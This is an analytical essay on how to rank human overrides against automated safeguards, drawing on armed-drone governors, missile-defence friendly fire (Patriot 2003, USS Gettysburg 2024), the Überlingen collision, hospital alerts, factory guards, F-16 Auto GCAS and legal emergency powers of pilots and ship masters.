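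The release procedure might block the shot, depending on how the programmers wrote it. If the software requires two codes whenever the inputs match those for a release, the drone does not fire. If it requires them only when somebody requests a release, the check never runs, because nobody has made a request.

The opposite error can occur after two officers release a shot. If the governor then lifts its block, the result becomes "cannot fire" even though the officers and the governor all now permit the shot. The 2021 guide suggests considering whether several people should be able to stop fire on a test range. If each had a stop button that reversed the setting, two people pressing at once would leave the weapon live.

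A safer design gives each command its own input. Let *G* mean that the governor permits the shot, *S* that somebody has stopped it, and *R* that a valid release is in force. The drone may fire only if:

not *S*, and (*G* or *R*)

| Situation | Exclusive-or | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Governor permits, somebody stops the shot | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Governor then forbids it, stop still on | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |
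| Governor forbids, two people release the shot | Can fire | Can fire |
| Governor then permits it, release still on | **Cannot fire** | Can fire |

With separate inputs, a stop always overrides the governor and the releasing officers, even if only one person presses it. If somebody cancels the stop, the governor's constraints apply to the drone again unless a valid release is in force.

The release also needs limits. If *R* is a single yes-or-no value, a release that two officers granted for the border rule would also let the drone fire after an ambulance pulled up beside the target. *R* should cover only the rules the officers selected, for one target, and become false if the shot would break any other rule. It should also expire, as the 2021 guide already recommends for target approvals that a drone still holds when it has communication problems. A stop should not expire on its own, because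 the weapon could become live again while people were standing in front of it.

### When holding fire kills

The argument for making a release harder than a stop has three premises:

1. Firing wrongly kills people and can't be undone, while holding fire wrongly usually leaves a chance to fire later.
2. Extra checks take time, which can make a stop useless but does little harm to a release.
3. A second person catches some of the first person's mistakes.

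All three are plausible for the depot drone. If the drone holds fire and the truck turns out to be hostile, the sergeant may still be able to fire a minute later, or the guards can close the gate. If the drone fires and the truck was delivering water, the driver's death can't be undone.

Even when a second officer does catch mistakes, requiring both to approve also blocks more justified releases. Suppose an officer wrongly approves 10% of the releases that should be refused and wrongly refuses 10% of those that should go ahead. If two officers judge independently and both must approve, they wrongly approve only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But they block 19% of the justified releases (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), nearly twice as many as one officer would. An army should accept this if taking a wrongful shot is much worse than failing to take a justified one.

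For missile defence, the first two premises can both be false. In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar detects an object 12 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 40 seconds, and the ship needs the last 10 to shoot it down. The governor blocks firing because the object is in a civilian air corridor. If the operator has to acknowledge three violations and spends eight seconds on each, six seconds remain to find a superior, explain the situation and enter the codes. If the object is a missile, the ship will have no second chance to fire, and the procedure is likely to get sailors killed.

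Firing quickly could be just as deadly as holding fire. Suppose the object is either a missile that would kill 50 sailors or an airliner carrying 150 people, and let *p* be the probability that it is a missile. The expected deaths are 50*p* from holding fire and 150(1 − *p*) from firing, so firing saves lives on average only if *p* is above 0.75. Holding fire can therefore be right even when it might kill people, though this calculation isn't a legal test. If no aircraft could be in the area, a mistaken shot would waste little more than an interceptor, and the threshold for firing could be much lower.

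The one-person stop also needs reconsidering here, because a nervous sailor who shuts down the whole defence could cause as many deaths as one who fires wrongly. The stop button could instead cancel a single engagement, in line with the 2021 guide's recommendation for a way to abort specific actions. A sailor who recognises an airliner could then protect it without leaving the ship undefended. Shutting down the entire system during an attack might reasonably require two people, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

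Moving the release earlier helps more than simplifying it. Before the ship enters dangerous waters, two officers could decide that the corridor rule won't protect an object flying lower and faster than any airliner. They would have hours to consult a lawyer, and their decision could expire when the ship left the area. The 2021 guide allows something similar. Under it, a machine may consent to fire using criteria, such as place and time, that the operator set or checked beforehand. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) favours this approach. It urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what operators can do after activating a weapon.

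US policy makes allowances for fast attacks. The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics*, written under an earlier version of Directive 3000.09, notes that the Pentagon let fully autonomous systems defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" but did not let them target humans. In such a defense, the weapon fires by default and the operator's only role is to stop it.

The operator's role can be very small. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has hardly any time to do so, and ask whether a human really controls it. They found that US policy required a way to terminate an engagement but gave operators no specific guidance on when or how to use it. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for banning weapons that no human supervises, but accepts that some supervised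 ones may be morally permissible under restrictive conditions. A reasonable condition would be that operators can usually recognise a bad target and stop the shot in time, which an army can measure in exercises.

### What the prototype's test showed

Arkin and colleagues built only part of the responsibility advisor, and their feasibility test covered the advice it gives before a mission. An experimenter played an inexperienced user who logged on and tried to start a mission in two scenarios. In the cemetery scenario, also used for the governor, the advisor gave the user the correct instructions, which were to fire on enemy fighters but not near cultural property.

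The other scenario came from video of an Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and someone then instructed the pilot to kill him. The advisor correctly displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners and under the laws of war.

The test showed that the software could find and display the right rules for two cases its designers had chosen. It did not test an override and could not show whether soldiers would read or act on the warnings. Arkin and colleagues were planning experiments on whether the advisor made people follow the rules more closely.

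The helicopter case also shows a weakness in the two-person release. If the person who gave the instruction was the pilot's superior, the two of them could have supplied both codes for an unlawful killing. A second approver from outside the chain of command, such as a military lawyer, would be a better safeguard but harder to reach quickly.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested something close to a release override in prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. In a trial of nearly 2,000 clinicians that began in 2006, researchers in Philadelphia compared two ways for doctors to get past a warning about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* explains that one group could easily override the warning on the screen, while the other had to call the pharmacy first.

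Clinicians who had to make a phone call dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% for those who saw only the ordinary warning. But according to Penn Medicine, the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the phone-call group had received a needed drug late. None of them came to harm. The group had 194 alerts, so there was about one delayed patient for every 50 alerts.

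That result supports both sides of the argument about release overrides. Requiring doctors to call a pharmacist prevented many risky orders that a warning alone would have let through. It also delayed some treatment that patients needed, which is the same kind of error as a missile defence system failing to fire when it should. The trial doesn't show whether pharmacists talked doctors out of bad orders or doctors didn't want to make the call.

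A similar barrier worked well where delay mattered less. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a study by Procop and colleagues in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They overrode only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Refusing an unnecessary blood test does little harm, and the doctor can usually order it the next day.

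On-screen warnings alone have a poor record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This is partly because many alerts are irrelevant, so clinicians get used to dismissing them. If a governor often blocked shots for bad reasons, soldiers might learn to tick off violations in the same way.

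Even people who take warnings seriously may override them often. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts recommending blood-pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. They most often said that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient first, which are sensible reasons to wait. Armies that log overrides should therefore also record the reasons and check whether they were sound.

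### Does a second person really check?

The calculation with two officers assumed that they judge independently. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested how well a second check works when people search for rare targets. Participants looked for the letter E in images resembling breast X-rays, either alone or in pairs. In the first experiment, paired participants could not see each other's marks.

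People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9% between them. Two independent people with the solo success rate should find about 64% (1 − 0.602²), so pairing did not make participants lazy. But pairs took almost twice as much total time per image (15.3 seconds instead of 8.0) and raised more false alarms.

In the second experiment, the second person could see the first person's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but pairs still found more targets than individuals. A release override is a different task, but the superior is also looking for something rare, a good reason to refuse. The advisor could encourage the superior to search independently by showing the video and the violated rules before the sergeant's explanation. That would take more time, which is another reason to arrange releases in advance where possible.

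Other experiments found less benefit from having pairs supervise automation. Cymek reviews a chemical-plant study in which each member of a pair checked automated decisions so much less than a person working alone that the pair together did not check significantly more. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) found that two-person crews and individuals using automated aids were equally likely to miss a problem when the aid failed to point it out. Training about over-reliance on automation made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed.

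This matters more for stopping a weapon than for releasing it. If the governor misclassifies an ambulance as a troop carrier, it reports no violation and the release procedure never begins. Somebody must then notice the error and press stop to save the ambulance, and a second operator at the console may not greatly increase the chance of that.

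## Overrides in aircraft, air defence and factories

US forces have mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, much as a governor might misidentify an ambulance as a troop carrier. Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024, although somebody had the authority to hold fire in all three cases.

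### Authority without time or information

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and missiles. Its job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), which relies on a friendly aircraft's transponder to answer a radio signal. They got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

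The Army had set the order of precedence beforehand. Its rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and criteria stored in the computer determined what counted as an attacking missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The order of precedence therefore led to the deaths of two allies even though everyone followed it.

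The crew could have held fire, but they had little information to base that decision on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They also had no codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF might have saved the aircraft, but it had a fault, probably in its power supply. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed it because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning.

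The Ministry of Defence thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting was not obviously the right choice. If the object had been a missile, the delay could have killed the crew, and they had no quick way to ask someone with a fuller picture of the airspace.

A second Patriot unit shot down a coalition jet that its system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing one more airman. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also described a case in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

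The Gettysburg's crew had more equipment and more people, but much of the equipment wasn't working. The cruiser was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the carrier's jets were returning after strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The crew mistook two of the jets, F/A-18 Super Hornets, for missiles and fired at both.

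Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the mistake developed. Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

Several other things went wrong at about the same time. The watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on a surveillance plane overhead had a fault, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had also failed without the people on watch knowing.

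The last failure was especially misleading. The lack of an IFF reply is some evidence that an object is hostile only if the ship's own equipment works. If it is broken, a friendly jet and an enemy missile both appear not to reply, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat the silence as evidence.

The captain had formal authority over the shot, but Navy investigators judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. This verdict is harsher than the one the Patriot crew received. The captain had more sources to check, and the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew.

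There was also little time to intervene. The ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. by the clock the investigators used. At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

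The War Zone also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from somebody other than the battle watch captain. A stop order could have prevented the second launch only if it had reached the right console within about a minute of the first launch. An order five minutes later could have protected only aircraft the ship had not yet fired at, such as a third Super Hornet it had already targeted.

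The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second crew accelerated away, and the missile missed them by about 100 feet. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025.

### Defaults that discouraged intervention

The Army had taught the Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They might have questioned their computers more if they had been trained to. The Ministry of Defence noted that their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a July 2003 briefing in which the Army acknowledged that for 12 years it had trained the relevant officers mainly to watch for ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

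That training suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a computer mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft. With 900 real missiles and the same number of flights, less than 0.5 per cent of its alarms would be false.

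An operator who has learned to trust every alarm would behave the same way in both wars. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of mistakes at 18% of engagements, which fits two friendly aircraft among 11 targets. Patriot was still unlikely to shoot at any particular friendly aircraft, since the two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. But the Defense Science Board estimated that the dozens of batteries could have had millions of chances to make such a mistake, so even a very low error rate could result in deaths.

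The default also had benefits. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A rule requiring crews to hesitate before every shot could have made that record worse. But the Army could have tightened the criteria for anti-radiation missiles without changing those for ballistic missiles. The criteria the Tornado met were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the British inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

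The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would help when operators have information the software lacks. It would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the operators and the computer lacked much of the same information. The board therefore also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor gives operators who know about it a reason to doubt the computer before the alarm sounds.

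The Navy's default also seems to have favoured firing. Investigators faulted the battle watch captain for failing to "negate" an engagement, a term from a Navy practice in which subordinates act on their own initiative unless a superior objects. The practice saves time against incoming missiles, but a confused superior who says nothing has in effect consented.

Subordinates can also speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake, which the Navy calls "forceful backup". Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser among the causes, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion in the strike group.

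Those causes are probably connected. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and many of them did not know when the jets were due back. The Aviationist quotes the investigators' finding that the plan "was not well understood on Gettysburg". A junior sailor who doesn't know when friendly aircraft are due has little basis for telling the captain that an incoming object is one of them.

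The remedies dealt with information and habits more than with rank. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure. The US Navy spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the Aegis combat system, which the Gettysburg and other warships use. It also started 15 training initiatives and found that the IFF problem affected other ships. None of these changes gave anyone a new right to stop a shot, though they should make the existing rights more useful.

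### Two orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) recorded 71 deaths in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The Tupolev's crew had received two clear orders that contradicted each other.

One instruction came from an air traffic controller in Zurich. The other came from the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), a device that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two devices coordinate to send the aircraft in opposite directions.

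The table gives the sequence of events.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
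| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Learmount, an aviation journalist, explains that the Tupolev's crew had acted on the controller's order within seven seconds, so they were already descending when TCAS told them to climb. The controller's repeated order may then have confirmed their decision. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* notes that the Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller about the TCAS advisory, and he had no reason to know that his instruction conflicted with it.

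The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had ranked the two sources in the same order, whichever they put first. The controller had not told the Boeing to change altitude, so its crew would have stayed level if they had put the controller first.

| | Boeing stays level (controller first) | Boeing descends (TCAS first) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends (controller first)** | They separate | Both descend |
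| **Tupolev climbs (TCAS first)** | They separate | They separate |

The collision happened in the one dangerous combination. This picture is simplified, because the aircraft also had to move far enough apart in time, but it shows why a sensible rule for each crew wasn't enough. A ranking that protects one aircraft can endanger it if the other crew uses a different ranking.

When TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions, the case for following TCAS is stronger. It coordinates the two aircraft directly, while a controller has to notice the conflict, speak to a crew and wait for them to respond. The BFU's investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the system's design allows no procedure after a resolution advisory except following it. They accepted that this could mean disobeying a controller.

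Albright, in *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, thinks it was unfair to blame the Tupolev's pilots. In 2002, US regulations told pilots to follow TCAS when it disagreed with a controller, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, did not address the question.

Regulators had already had a warning on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard received advisories from TCAS and a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting order. The pilots saw each other, and the jets missed by about 35 feet, according to Albright. Eleven people were seriously injured.

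ICAO has since told pilots to follow the advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, ranks advisories above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The exception makes sense because TCAS detects other aircraft, not terrain, so a crew following an advisory to descend could hit a mountain.

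Settling precedence in advance is therefore a good remedy for this kind of accident, because regulators have months to make a decision that a crew would otherwise have to make in half a minute. It would not have helped in the case of the Gettysburg, where nobody disputed who ranked above whom.

### Safeguards that make the job harder

Precedence is also clear in most factories, yet workers often ignore it. Many machines have an interlocked guard, which stops the moving parts when somebody opens it. The law requires protection, the manufacturer builds the guard and the employer tells workers to leave it alone, so a worker who bypasses it overrides all three higher layers.

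Workers often defeat the protective devices on machines. In 2006 the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, then known as the HVBG, published a survey of the metalworking industry, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. It estimated that workers had defeated about 37% of these devices, either permanently or from time to time. The estimate comes from questionnaires rather than inspections and covers only one industry, so it doesn't show how common the practice is in factories generally. But even if the true figure were half as high, a few reckless individuals could hardly account for it.

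The motives for defeating safeguards are mostly practical. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocked guards, contains a checklist for designers. For each task, the designer asks whether workers can do it with the safeguard in place, and whether defeating the safeguard would make the work faster or more convenient, give a better view, improve precision, reduce physical effort or avoid interruptions.

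In a hypothetical factory, a lathe operator must open the machine's guard 30 times in an eight-hour shift to clear metal shavings. If each stop and restart takes 40 seconds, the guard takes up 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. A supervisor who sets a production target without allowing for those minutes has given the worker conflicting instructions. The worker will hear about a missed target that afternoon, but may bypass the guard for years without being injured.

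Employers can therefore encourage workers to defeat the guard, even while forbidding it, by rewarding the output this makes possible. Punishing one worker leaves the next with the same conflict between the rule and the target. Allowing 20 minutes in the target for clearing shavings would remove the conflict, as would a lathe that cleared its own.

The conflict is worse when a task is impossible with the guard closed. A technician looking for a fault may need to see the tool moving, but a manufacturer that considered only normal production may have left no permitted way to do that. A better design allows an exception for this task alone, through a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open and stops as soon as the technician releases a control.

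Without such a mode, a defeated guard works like a release override with no second approver, no record and no time limit. The next person to use the lathe may not know that the guard has been defeated, much as the sailors who came on watch did not know that the IFF was down.

Strict enforcement is still sometimes necessary, because some workers would remove even a well-designed guard to save a few seconds, and a colleague could lose a hand. But when workers keep defeating the same guard, the employer should look for a problem with the machine or the production target before blaming the workers.

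### How the F-16's ground-avoidance system ranks its goals

The US Air Force faced a similar problem with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control away from F-16 pilots. It prevents the aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

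According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force organisation that supplies its fighter squadrons, the system prompts the pilot to act when its software recognises that the aircraft is likely to crash. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back. The design also has to let the pilot intervene during the manoeuvre.

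The designers ranked three requirements in advance:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains why avoiding ground collisions, the system's purpose, comes last. Pilots turn off automatic systems that constantly interfere with their flying, and a system can't save anyone when it is off. Unwanted climbs could also distract or disorient a pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

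The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Suppose a version that intervened more readily could prevent all of them, but annoyed pilots so much that they sometimes turned it off. Assuming every flight were equally dangerous and pilots always left the existing version on, the new version would save fewer lives if pilots turned it off on more than 2% of flights.

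The ranking works only because the designers defined interference as an automatic manoeuvre made when no collision is imminent. If every automatic manoeuvre counted, the system would never act, because doing nothing would fully satisfy the first two requirements, which take strict priority over the third. Under the designers' definition, the system leaves the pilot in control during a deliberate low pass but takes over for a few seconds if the pilot has passed out in a dive.

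The system also has to default to acting when it gets no response, because an unconscious pilot can't approve a rescue. A conscious pilot can cancel a mistaken climb, which is usually much less harmful than a mistaken missile launch. An air-defence system with the same default would fire whenever the crew hesitated.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this type before the end of that year, when the work had barely started. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, and it has been on the F-35 since 2019. Lockheed Martin, which makes both aircraft, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved on its *Auto GCAS* page. Neither count has a clear date, so one later rescue may explain the difference.

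Most of the rescues are probably genuine, because the system is designed to wait until a crash is imminent, though some of the pilots might still have recovered without help. The counts are less useful for measuring how often the system fails, because they omit crashes it should have prevented and flights on which a pilot had switched it off.

### Conflicts that never reach an accident report

Investigators rarely study a conflict that somebody resolved safely. If a Patriot crew distrusted an alarm, waited 20 seconds and saw the computer reclassify the target as an aircraft, there was no accident to investigate. A pilot who followed TCAS against a controller's order and landed normally may have filed a short report or none. The Japanese near miss attracted attention partly because people were hurt.

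It is hard to tell from accidents whether people should override machines more or less often. Suppose operators overrule a system 1,000 times, and are right 990 times and wrong ten times. If only the ten mistakes lead to accidents, an archive of accident reports will make overriding look much more dangerous than it is. The archive could also exaggerate the danger of trusting the machine, because it leaves out the times the machine was right and the operator did nothing.

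The causes that investigators list may also be present when no accident happens. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the firing doctrine, the crew's isolation and the aircraft's route. Most of these were probably also present on many nights without a death. The Gettysburg's IFF and Link 16 systems had failed frequently for weeks before the ship fired on a friendly jet.

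Investigators can still learn a lot by tracing how one event led to another. The British board could say with some confidence that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot, because the computer would not have classified the aircraft as a missile. But the board could not tell from one accident whether repairing transponders, retraining crews or moving the flight path would save the most lives, because that would require knowing how often each problem occurs on flights that end safely.

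Hindsight is another difficulty. The Gettysburg's investigators could compare radar tracks, radio calls and interviews over many months, while the captain had to interpret the radar and radio during an attack. The investigators tried to judge him by the information he had at the time, but it is hard to forget which clues turned out to matter. Outsiders also can't check all of their reasoning, since the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

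Recent cases are harder still to classify. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026 during an Iranian attack, and all six aircrew survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause because the investigation had just begun. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that a full investigation is under way. Both incidents happened amid missile and drone attacks, but they may not have had the same causes as the Gettysburg incident.

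Armies and airlines could fill part of the gap by recording ordinary operations. For each conflict between a person and a machine, they would log what each proposed, how many seconds the person had, what the screen showed and which was right. Air-defence crews could produce such records in exercises, where instructors know which targets are friendly and can secretly insert a broken IFF receiver. An army could then count how often crews notice the fault and hold fire.

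## When the law gives an individual the last word

For some emergencies, lawmakers have given the final decision to one person on the spot, even over the objection of that person's employer. In those cases law still comes first, but the individual ranks above the institution rather than below it.

### Pilots and ship masters

Under section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" how the aircraft operates. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required". Afterwards, the pilot must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

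"This part" means Part 91, the general flight rules, so the power doesn't extend to other laws. The pilot may also break those rules only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may break a speed limit to reach a runway, but may not keep speeding once the danger has passed. If the pilot departs from an air traffic controller's clearance, FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires the pilot to tell the controller as soon as possible and get a new one. Otherwise the controller might send another aircraft into the same airspace.

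Unlike the two-code release that Arkin's group proposed for armed robots, this power needs nobody's approval. The pilot acts first and explains later.

The master, or captain, of a merchant ship can similarly overrule their employer on safety and pollution. IMO's *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (1993), from the UN's shipping agency, requires each company to state in its own safety system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on these matters. The code became binding on the first types of ship in July 1998, as IMO (1995) had anticipated.

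The main treaty on ship safety, known as SOLAS, also protects the master from pressure. In the wording given by Ship Inspection, no one, including the owner, the charterer and the operating company, may "prevent or restrict" a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgement, for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. The UK adopted an earlier version of this rule in *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997). The regulations left intact the powers of harbour masters and of the local pilots who guide ships into port.

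Suppose a company orders a container ship to reach Rotterdam by Thursday, and the master sees a dangerous storm on the route. The master may take shelter and arrive on Saturday, and the company cannot legally forbid it, whatever the delay costs. But if the master just wants a weekend in port, the company's schedule applies, because the law protects the master's judgement about danger rather than an operator preference.

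In the earlier notation, the allowed set is normally *C* = *L* ∩ *R* ∩ *O*. When the master makes a safety decision, the company's set *R* no longer applies, which leaves *L* ∩ *O*. The pilot's emergency power goes further and enlarges *L*, making normally illegal manoeuvres temporarily lawful. Software that applied a fixed ranking of layers would get both cases wrong. It would need information about whether an emergency exists, who may declare one and which rules the emergency overrides.

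### Emergency powers at a distance

There are good reasons to trust a pilot or ship's master on board. They usually have the best view of the danger and no time to ask for permission, and they will suffer the consequences of a bad decision. Someone flying a drone from the ground may see less and is in no danger from a crash.

The FAA at first proposed to give remote pilots of small drones no emergency powers, reasoning that small drones are easy to manoeuvre and land, so a pilot in trouble could bring one down without breaking a rule. The agency changed its mind in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), and Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency* reproduces its explanation. Commenters had pointed out that landing can be the dangerous choice. If a crewed aircraft approaches from below, for example, a descending drone might hit it, and the safest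 escape may be to climb above the legal altitude.

The final rule, eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, gives remote pilots nearly the same emergency power as pilots on board. In its explanation, the FAA attached two conditions. Remote pilots must put human life first, so they are expected to sacrifice the drone if it endangers anyone. They also can't use the power for a situation they foresaw before take-off, and have to delay the flight or change the plan instead.

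The agency declined to prescribe responses to particular emergencies because the safest response depends on the surroundings. In its example, a lost radio link may be an emergency if the drone could hit somebody on the ground, but not if no people or crewed aircraft are nearby.

Giving the power to a remote pilot also creates a problem when the drone loses its link. The pilot may still have the authority to deviate from the rules but can no longer send the drone a command. The drone follows the instructions its programmers and pilot gave it beforehand, and the rule gives the software no emergency power of its own.

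Programming a deviation in advance doesn't clearly solve this. If engineers write "climb above the altitude limit when an aircraft approaches from below", they have foreseen the situation, and the FAA's explanation excludes foreseen situations. A lawyer could reply that the engineers foresaw the type of emergency but not the particular one. An explicit exception to the altitude rule for such responses, approved by the regulator, would be safer.

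The FAA's proposed rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, known as Part 108, would give the last word to a manager instead of the person watching the drone. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the agency as making an operations supervisor the "final authority" over all of a company's unmanned aircraft. A separate flight coordinator would have tactical oversight. This arrangement makes sense if one company flies hundreds of drones and software does most of the flying, but it would again place the institution above the individual operator. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

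Shipping regulators have tried to preserve the master's authority. IMO's *MASS Code*, which covers autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, tells companies to maintain the master's overriding authority. The master may command from a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, though only one is responsible at a time. When an emergency alarm goes off, the master and other designated people should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

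The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but isn't binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version to enter into force.

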